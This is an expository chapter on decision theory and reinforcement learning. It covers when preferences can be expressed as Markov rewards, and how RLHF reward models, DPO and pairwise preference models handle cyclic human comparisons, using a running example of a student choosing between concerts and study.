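In reinforcement learning, reward functions score single steps, whereas the utility functions so far have scored whole outcomes, such as an evening or a gamble over evenings. A step consists of the situation an agent is in, called a state, and the action it takes there. A sequence of steps is called a history.

### From steps to histories

Suppose Mara plans several nights in a row and spends each one at a concert (C) or studying (S). A utility function on histories takes a whole sequence, such as C, S, S, and returns one number. A reward function takes one night and returns a number for that night. The usual way to turn rewards into a utility is to add them up, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

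u = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If a concert has a reward of 2, a night of study has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, then C, S, S has a utility of 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71. The sequence S, S, C has a utility of 1 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 3.52, so Mara would rather have the concert first.

Rewards always determine a utility function on histories in this way, but few utility functions on histories come from rewards. Over 30 nights there are 2³⁰ possible histories, more than a billion, and a utility function can assign any number to each. A reward function that depends on the night and the activity contains only 60 numbers, which determine the utility of every history. The small size is useful because a computer can find the best plan by working backwards from the last night, without listing the histories. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that researchers have valued rewards more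 for this convenience than for the range of goals rewards can express.

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, an idea now known as the reward hypothesis. If this is right, a designer can give a machine any goal by choosing suitable rewards.

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7, like a utility of 7, means nothing by itself. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank an agent's policies in the same order. On this view, we can test the reward hypothesis by asking which preferences rewards can express.

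### One more axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from a preference relation over finite histories and gambles on them. If the relation satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value matches the preferences. If each step's reward is the amount by which that step raises u, the rewards add up to u. For example, if C has a utility of 2 and C followed by S has a utility of 5, then studying on the second night has a reward of 3.

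This reward can depend on everything that happened earlier, so the agent would need a perfect memory, and the designer would still have to specify one number for each history. It is harder to determine when a Markov reward exists, meaning one that depends only on the current step.

Bowling and colleagues answer it with one further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history or gamble A with the step t put in front of it. The axiom requires that putting t in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number γ(t) between 0 and 1. A preference relation doesn't contain differences in value, so the axiom has to express this as indifference between two gambles:

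- a 1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t·A, and otherwise B
- a 1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t·B, and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses with an even chance of having to go through t first. The agent doesn't mind whether t delays A or B, even if A is much better.

For a case with a discount, suppose t is a night of study with a reward of 1 and γ(t) is 0.5. Let A and B be holidays with utilities of 10 and 4. Then t·A has a utility of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and t·B has a utility of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the night of study halves the difference in utility from 6 to 3. The first gamble now gives t·A with a chance of 2/3 and B with a chance of 1/3, so its expected utility is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 16/3. The second gives t·B with a chance of 2/3 and A with a chance of 1/3, so its expected utility is also 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 16/3.

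By the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, a preference relation satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if expected utility represents it and the utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. Here r is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount that may differ from step to step.

Given the older theorem, this one is easy to check. If B is the empty history, the two gambles have equal expected utility only if u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the required form with r(t) = u(t). Conversely, if utility has this form, both gambles have expected utility (r(t) + γ(t)u(A) + γ(t)u(B)) / (1 + γ(t)), since swapping A and B doesn't change this value.

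A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a constant of 1 gives a plain total. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after t matters, which is how the formula represents the end of a game. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues count one as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. They present this as one reasonable convention among several.

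The axiom excludes some ordinary preferences. Suppose Mara prefers a concert to studying on most nights, but prefers studying on the night after a concert. Putting a concert before both options reverses her preference. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward over these steps represents her preferences.

### Discounts and what might have happened

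Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier results. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether the discount should be the same at every step. In his example, a walker follows a cliff forever along a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50). He can jump down a level but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes with jumps. He shows that if the model has one state for each path, no fixed discount below 1 can reproduce all the utilities. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one.

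The walker's preferences don't seem irrational, so Pitis lets the discount vary with the state and action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards count for less in the long run. He also proves that a model with a fixed discount can still give the best policy its correct value. A fixed discount therefore does the most harm when we need to compare suboptimal policies.

Pitis states preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, rather than over histories. A history leaves out risks that did not materialise. If Mara cycles home drunk and arrives safely, her history may look as good as one in which she took a taxi, but the two policies are very different. The drawback is that comparisons between different starting states are hypothetical, because an agent only chooses between policies from the state it is already in. Pitis asks us to imagine choosing before we know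 where we will start.

A similar difficulty arises when preferences depend on the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) begins with a relation over pairs of a history and a plan, and derives from it a separate relation for each history. It starts with pairs because separate relations alone would not let us compare a plan after one history with a plan after another. We could know what Mara wants to do after a concert, and what she wants to do after studying, without knowing which of the two situations she would rather be in.

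*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a simpler condition called memorylessness, which says that an agent's preference between two futures from the same state doesn't depend on how it got there. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, memorylessness gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) may be greater than 1. Requiring γ(t) to be at most 1 therefore adds the assumption that the future never matters more because of what came before it.

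### Left then right, or right then left

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must use rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. Alice's rewards succeed if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse.

Suppose Bob can go left or right in each of two successive states, and Alice wants him to go left once and right once, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first state, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the second, after any discount.

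| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| left, then right | a + d | yes |
| right, then left | b + c | yes |
| left, then left | a + c | no |
| right, then right | b + d | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, they have the same total V, so the unacceptable totals add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both must equal V. All four policies are then optimal, so Alice can't make only the acceptable ones optimal.

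She would also fail if she let the acceptable policies have different totals and required only that each total be higher than both unacceptable ones. The acceptable totals would then have to add up to more than the unacceptable totals, but the two sums are equal.

The same preference arises in ordinary life, for example if Mara wants to go to exactly one concert this weekend and doesn't mind which night. A utility function on histories can represent it by assigning 1 to each history that contains exactly one concert and 0 to the others. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task in which Bob may move in any direction on a grid, as long as he always moves in the same direction.

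These preferences also violate temporal γ-indifference. After a concert on Friday, Mara would rather study on Saturday, and after studying on Friday, she would rather go to a concert. The axiom allows a Friday activity to shrink the difference between the Saturday options, but it requires Mara to rank them in the same order after either activity.

Alice can solve the problem by changing the states. If the second state records what Bob did in the first, she can give him 1 for changing direction and 0 for everything else. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues resolved the example this way in 2022. The failure therefore depends on which set of states Alice uses. But changing the states can greatly increase their number, because states that record every past choice must distinguish all the billion histories.

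In another example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, and Alice accepts just one of them. No reward function can distinguish the two. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, since both policies always produce the same history. Their view seems right if a goal concerns what actually happens, though Alice may have good reason to care what Bob would do in a situation that hasn't come up.

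If Alice's environment is known and has finitely many states, she can use an efficient procedure from Abel and colleagues that either finds suitable rewards or reports that none exist. Each requirement is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, as in Ng and Russell's method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Abel and colleagues also ran tests on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

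These tasks are random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often rewards fail on tasks that people care about. The theorem also establishes only that some environments contain impossible tasks. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment contains one, is too strong, because in an environment with a single state Alice can always reward the acceptable actions equally and the others less.

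### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of task that designers care about. They require rewards to rank all policies correctly, because a learning system rarely finds the best policy and its designer needs it to choose well among the rest. This is stricter than requiring only that one particular policy be optimal, which they show some Markov reward can always achieve if that policy involves no randomness or memory.

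In the first kind of task, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that if some single Markov reward orders the policies as the rule does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Except in trivial cases, this means no single Markov reward can express a rule that gives one reward absolute priority, maximises the lowest total, or requires one total to reach a threshold. Mara's weekend is an example of the second rule. If we score each plan by the smaller of its number of concerts and its number of study nights, the plans with one of each score 1 and the others score 0.

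The second kind of task involves caution about risk. Skalse and Abate's example is someone who prefers a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent such caution by applying to the total a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, while half the square root of 11 is about 1.7, so the sure 5 ranks higher. But the square root of a total isn't the sum of the square roots of its parts. How much another 5 matters depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward can't reflect that.

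Skalse and Abate make this precise for discounts of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards put all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then the totals under one are a positive multiple of the totals under the other, plus a constant. They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way and so already records the past. As with Alice's task, a larger set of states can help.

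The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, depends on what the agent could do. One of their examples is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Bob can obey this without ever going back, so Alice can't tell from a record of his steps whether he has obeyed. If she has a complete map, she can penalise every state with no way back, but on a different map she would have to penalise different states. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent Markov reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

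They argue that this defeats the purpose of learning from rewards, since people use such methods when they don't know the environment in advance. The objection is weaker for a robot in a warehouse that its designers have mapped. But ordinary tasks can have the same problem. Abel and colleagues found tasks that a reward function can express in each of several environments separately, but that no single reward function can express in all of them.

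Some of these limits disappear if we replace the single reward with a richer formalism. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of policies that don't involve randomness. For Mara's weekend, one reward can count concerts and another can count nights of study, and a plan is acceptable if both totals reach 1. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other formalisms. In a two-state case like Alice's, temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually reach A", can express an order of policies that Markov rewards can't. However, in an environment without chance, temporal logic can only sort policies without randomness into two groups, so unlike a Markov reward, it can't rank three of them.

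### Best policies without rewards

A larger memory doesn't help with preferences that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose Mara wants as many concerts as possible, provided she studies at least ten hours a week on average.

| Week | Concerts | Hours of study |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| Exam week | 0 | 12 |

She prefers A to B, because B falls short of ten hours. Now suppose there is an even chance that she has an exam week and can't choose. If she plans A for when she can choose, she expects half a concert and 11 hours. If she plans B, she expects one and a half concerts and 10.5 hours. Both plans meet the condition, so she now prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that problems with constraints on expected totals can also violate continuity.

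Mara also can't carry out her own best plan. Before she knows whether it is exam week, she plans B. When she learns that it isn't, she has only nine hours of study ahead of her, and she switches to A. No policy is best at both moments, although her preferences are complete and transitive throughout.

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) give the agent a preference relation over gambles on histories instead of rewards. A policy is optimal if, after every history that could occur, it leads to a gamble at least as good as any alternative. They prove that completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee an optimal policy, but that adding a condition called consistency does, at least when there are finitely many steps, actions and observations.

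Consistency is a weak form of independence. It requires that replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the whole gamble worse. Unlike independence, it allows the agent to be indifferent to the change even when the replacement is strictly better. Mara violates consistency because replacing B with A made her gamble worse.

We can find the optimal policy by working backwards, as with rewards. For each history that is one step from the end, we choose the best last action. Then we choose the best action one step earlier, given those choices, and so on. Completeness and transitivity ensure that there is always a best action. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one chance event never makes the whole plan worse.

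Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of preferences that have optimal policies but that no reward function can represent, even one that depends on the whole history. One agent maximises one utility and uses another only to break ties. The other maximises expected utility among plans with no chance of a disaster. If every available plan has some chance of a disaster, it cares only about reducing that chance. Both agents' preferences violate continuity, like those of the person in Gustafsson's example who wouldn't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar.

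So an agent can make optimal choices without a reward function, and the usual method for finding them still works. But the agent needs complete preferences, at least between the gambles it might face. If Mara can't rank dinner against the concert, neither is at least as good as the other, so by this definition she has no optimal choice between them.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner to prove that preferences that are complete, transitive, independent and memoryless, but not continuous, correspond to rewards that are lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The agent compares the total rewards lexicographically, using the first number in each list and moving to the next only if there is a tie.

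Two numbers are enough to represent an agent that ranks any plan with a chance of disaster, however small, below every safe plan. The first number tracks the probability of staying safe, and the second tracks the ordinary reward. In a four-step example, the agent gives up a large reward to avoid states that each carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From a state where both directions are equally risky, it pursues the reward.

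Almost everything a real machine does changes the risk of an accident slightly, so the first number would determine nearly every choice and the second would hardly matter. A designer could ignore very small differences in risk, but many of them can add up to a large one.

### Different rewards for the same preferences

When one Markov reward fits, others usually do too. Designers often add extra rewards to help a machine learn, a practice called reward shaping. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and motivates herself by aiming to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards improvement and ignores setbacks, she earns the most reward by getting faster, slowing down and getting faster again forever.

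She can prevent this by making each setback cost as much as the matching improvement earned. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this idea in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over n steps, all the potentials in the middle cancel. The total changes by only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term fades away as n grows. Every policy from the same starting state then gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can change which policy is best.

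Skalse and Abate mention two other changes that preserve the order of policies: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose Mara queues for a ticket and has an even chance of getting one. A reward of 10 for getting it and 0 for missing out has the same average as a reward of 5 either way, so both order policies the same way. If the venue adds seats and her chance rises to 0.9, the first reward averages 9 and the second still averages 5. If staying at home has a reward of 6, the best policy is then to queue under the first reward function and to stay at home under the second. Two reward functions can therefore order policies identically in one environment and differently in another.

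This freedom is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, in which the preferences determine the reward up to a positive multiple. Their theorem starts from preferences between all finite histories, including histories of different lengths. Shaping changes some of those preferences because it adds an amount that depends on where a history ends. It preserves the order only of policies that start in the same place and run indefinitely.

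How much an observer can learn about rewards therefore depends on which comparisons the observer sees. Suppose Mara's total reward is the sum of her rewards on two nights, and let g₁ and g₂ be how much more reward she gets from a concert than from studying on the first and second nights, respectively.

- If her best plan is two concerts, the observer learns that g₁ and g₂ are both positive.
- If Mara also ranks the other plans, the observer learns which of the two is larger. She prefers a concert on the first night only to one on the second night only if g₁ is greater than g₂.
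- If she also ranks gambles, the observer learns their ratio. Suppose she is indifferent between a concert on the second night only and an even chance of a concert on the first night only or no concert at all. Then g₂ is half of g₁.

None of this shows whether Mara enjoys studying, because adding 5 to the reward for both activities on a given night raises the value of all four plans equally. To find out, the observer has to see her compare histories of different lengths, for example by letting her end the weekend early. A machine that guessed the wrong reward level could plan her two nights perfectly and still choose wrongly when it could send her home after one.

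## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward for every reply that a chatbot might give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies. A rater who picks the better of two replies supplies one small piece of a preference relation. The reward model is a function that gives each reply a number.

### From votes to scores

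Suppose Mara asks a chatbot how to spend her free evening, and it can recommend studying (S), dinner (D) or the concert (C). Raters see two recommendations at a time and choose one. They often disagree, so the data for each pair is the percentage of raters who chose one recommendation over the other.

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply x a score r(x) and assumes that

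P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often describe human error with the same formula.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is

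−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the model gave the reply the rater preferred an 88% chance of winning, the loss is 0.13. If it gave that reply only a 12% chance, the loss is 2.13, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A neural network computes the scores from the text of the question and the reply, so it can score replies that no rater has seen.

The chatbot then learns to maximize the average score of its replies minus β times a penalty that grows as those replies become less like the ones it gave before this training.

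Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, but the gaps between scores are meaningful, unlike those in an ordinal utility function. The gap between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles to get meaningful gaps, while reward models get them from disagreement in raters' choices. If every rater always chose S over D and D over C, the data would give only an order, and training would keep pushing the scores further apart. The gaps therefore measure how reliably raters choose one reply over another, which may differ from how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a reply with its one spelling mistake corrected, so a trivial improvement can produce a large gap.

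The formula also requires more than transitivity. If S beats D 70% of the time and D beats C 70% of the time, each has odds of 7 to 3. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so S must beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. If raters choose S over C only 75% of the time, the majority preferences are still transitive, but no scores fit all three percentages exactly.

### Direct preference optimisation

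In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the original chatbot gives reply x, and π(x) for the probability after training. For any scores r, the policy that does best after paying the penalty makes π(x) proportional to π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β). Rearranging this gives

r(x) − r(y) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The right-hand side contains only the chatbot's own probabilities, so direct preference optimisation substitutes it for the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of recommending the concert but doesn't change the probability of recommending dinner, the implied odds that a rater prefers the concert to dinner are 2 to 1.

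This method has no separate reward model, but it still gives each reply a score, which is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the method therefore keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Comparisons that no scores can fit are as much a problem for it as for a reward model.

### A cycle that the scores erase

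Suppose raters choose C over D, D over S and S over C, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores must predict as many wins for each recommendation as it had. If raters see the three pairs equally often, each recommendation wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, or 50% overall. Equal scores predict this, so they fit best, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as chance. A model that could predict 70% for each pair would have a loss of 0.61.

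These scores provide no training signal for changing what a chatbot recommends. They would have been the same if the raters had no preferences.

The scores also depend on how often the developer asks about each pair. If raters compare the concert with dinner ten times as often as either other pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.36 for the concert, 0 for studying and −0.36 for dinner. The model then predicts that the concert beats studying 59% of the time, although raters chose studying 70% of the time. If the extra comparisons were between dinner and studying instead, dinner would score highest.

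Raters with different transitive rankings can produce a cycle when their answers are pooled, just as Mara's changing rankings could. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for inconsistent comparisons by language models. But a mix of rankings can't fully explain a 70% cycle. As with Tversky's gambles, strict transitive rankings can't make the three frequencies add up to more than 2, and here they add up to 2.1. If the same mix of raters judged all three pairs, some of them must have answered in a cycle.

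*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if they contain no majority cycle (Condorcet cycle). This can hold only if the scores have to reflect which reply each majority prefers, but not the size of the majority. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of replies grows. A chatbot can produce a vast number of replies, so cycles probably exist for most questions. They may not matter much, because the replies in a cycle could be nearly tied, or so bad that the chatbot would never give them.

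Even without a cycle, training may not find scores that match every majority. Suppose D beats S 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, and S beats C 95% of the time. Scores of 2 for D, 1 for S and 0 for C would match all three majorities. But S wins 70% of its comparisons on average and D only 55%, so Bradley–Terry training gives S the highest score. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a large majority should count for more than a narrow one.

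### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

The Hodge decomposition measures how much of a set of comparisons the scores can express. Mathematicians developed it to study flows, and Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues applied it to rankings in 2011. Each pair of options gets a strength, such as the logarithm of the odds that the first option wins. The strength is positive if the first option wins and changes sign if we swap the two. The decomposition splits these strengths into differences between scores and a remainder made up entirely of cycles.

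Suppose S beats D by 2, D beats C by 1, and S and C are level. In log-odds, these correspond to majorities of 88%, 73% and 50%. When we have a strength for every pair, an option's score is its average strength against all the options, counting 0 against itself:

- S: (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3
- D: (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1/3
- C: (0 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1/3

The differences between these scores fit the strengths with the smallest possible sum of squared errors, and the scores are unique up to an added constant. Subtracting the score differences from the strengths leaves the cyclic part.

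| Pair | Strength | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over S | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The remainder is a pure cycle in which S beats D, D beats C and C beats S, each by 1. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up, 2 + 3 = 5, and 3 of the 5 units of squared strength are cyclic. The scores tie dinner with the concert, even though dinner won their direct comparison, and put studying ahead of the concert, even though those two were level.

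Bradley–Terry training matches win percentages rather than log-odds, so it would give a slightly different answer here, with dinner a little above the concert. The two methods agree on the cycle of 70% majorities, where each strength is 0.85, all the scores are equal, and all the squared strength is cyclic.

A table of pairwise preferences can vary in many more ways than a set of scores. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs, but their scores contain only 99 independent differences. The table's other 4,851 dimensions can represent only cycles. Only data can show how cyclic human preferences are.

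### Letting two chatbots compete

Researchers can keep the cyclic part of raters' preferences by training a model that takes two replies and predicts which one a rater would choose. Like a preference relation, the model compares two options, but it returns a probability instead of yes or no. It doesn't give each reply a score for the chatbot to maximise, so researchers need another objective.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, treats the problem as a game. Two policies each give a reply, and the preference model predicts the winner. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the goal is the policy π that does best against its most dangerous opponent π′:

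max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a "von Neumann winner".

For the cycle of 70% majorities, the equilibrium is to recommend studying, dinner and the concert with probability one-third each. Any fixed recommendation would lose to one of the others 70% of the time, but this mixture wins half the time against each of the three. When dinner beats each alternative 55% of the time, the equilibrium is to always recommend dinner, whereas studying has the highest Bradley–Terry score.

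Mara may not be better off with a random recommendation, since she gets only one evening. The equilibrium guarantees that no other chatbot policy would please raters more in a direct comparison, but it gives her no reason to think tonight's recommendation is better than the alternatives.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also suggests that the equilibrium could fit the diversity of human preferences better, but a case with two replies gives some reason to doubt this. If 60% of raters prefer a short reply and 40% a long one, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives the short reply. A chatbot that started out giving the two replies equally often and was trained on Bradley–Terry scores would give the short reply 60% of the time with β set to 1, and 98% of the time with β set to 0.1. At least in this case, how often the chatbot gives the reply the minority prefers depends more on the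 penalty than on whether it was trained with a model that compares pairs or one that scores single replies.

### Arrows instead of scores

A model that reads two replies together has practical drawbacks. Ranking K replies takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of K, and its answer can change when the replies swap places. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each reply a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, reply x gets two numbers (a, b), reply y gets (c, d), and the strength of x over y is

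ad − bc.

Swapping the replies reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is always 1, the strength is a − c, a difference in scores, so Bradley–Terry is a special case.

The two numbers for each reply can also be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. Suppose the arrows for C, D and S all have length 1, with D a third of a turn anticlockwise from C, and S a third of a turn anticlockwise from D. The formula then gives C over D, D over S and S over C a strength of 0.87 each, which the logistic function converts to 70%. Two numbers per reply are therefore enough to reproduce the cycle that was lost with single scores.

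Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough lists of numbers can reproduce any table of preference strengths. In their experiments, their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. They also report that their model was consistently more accurate than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design can't always represent a reply that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose a fourth recommendation beats S, D and C, which still form a cycle. Arrows on a flat surface can't represent this, because an arrow beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and the three arrows in the cycle are spread all the way round. With longer lists, a fourth arrow can beat all three, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any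 fixed length there is some cycle that no arrow can beat in full. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the arrows, much as the Hodge decomposition suggests, so that a reply with a high enough score can beat every member of any cycle.

The test used data with three replies that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. Both kinds of model first learned to recognise the fourth reply as the winner, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. Three of the six possible pairs include that reply, and guessing gets half of the other three right. Both then learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to recognise the winner sooner and ended with higher accuracy.

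Huang and colleagues also trained the models on an existing preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four replies.

| Preference model | Accuracy with Gemma-2B | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Arrows, two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Arrows, four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, two numbers and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
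| Hybrid, four numbers and a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

On the larger model, arrows alone were no better than scores, and the hybrid gained less than a point. Small design changes matter about as much. Letting the arrows vary in length raised the four-number hybrid's accuracy on Llama to 71.25%. The test also can't show much benefit from representing cycles, because it scores models on finding the best replies, and a cycle has no best reply.

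The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues used the models to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a set of hard questions, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons, against 42.1% with arrows and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry scores. Versions of GPT-4 judged the replies. The full method also includes a new training schedule that emphasises the scores early and gradually brings in the cycles. That schedule accounted for 1.75 points on another test, AlpacaEval 2.0. These results are a reason to try pairwise methods, but they don't show that the improvement comes from cycles in human preferences.

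### How cyclic are real ratings?

There is little direct evidence of cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both constructed the cycles on which the scores failed, deriving them from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 rated replies on several qualities. Their results show what each model can represent if cycles exist.

Ordinary rating data often can't contain a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three replies to the same question and a comparison for each pair, and many datasets have only two replies per question. Huang and colleagues' hybrid doesn't measure cycles either. In a true Hodge decomposition, each option's cyclic strengths cancel out, as in Mara's table. That would require the hybrid's arrows to average to zero, but in a trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the part of the model meant for cycles had probably absorbed some of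 the ranking too.

Models that compare pairs of responses and models that score each response separately perform almost equally well on RewardBench 2. This is weak evidence that preference cycles are rare or weak in the training data, because neither the data nor the benchmark was designed to reveal them.

Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters would agree that often if 84% of them preferred the same response in every pair, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A developer could treat the first case as noise around a shared ranking, but in the second, raters may want different things.

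Pooling can also hide changes within one person. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the usual methods treat every label as independent. He describes preference modelling as, at best, compressing a reward with many dimensions into a single number. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) compare collecting ratings to designing a survey, partly because raters sometimes override their own judgements to teach a system the norms they think it should follow.

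### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

When raters compare short clips of a robot or a game instead of single replies, the reward model has to score every step. The usual method adds up the rewards within each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens during it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people compare clips only by their total reward. Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual method predicts a 50% chance of a person preferring either one, but most people would prefer the first.

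Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end).

The best total from ten steps away is −10. The van that drives towards its destination earns −2 and then needs eight more steps, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The other van earns −2 and is now twelve steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

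To see which account fits people better, they taught participants recruited online to steer a van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for a coin toss. A typical choice had a probability of about 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. In a further test, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which also supports regret.

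With few human preferences to learn from, the regret method also more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With larger datasets, both methods did so reliably, although Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward method.

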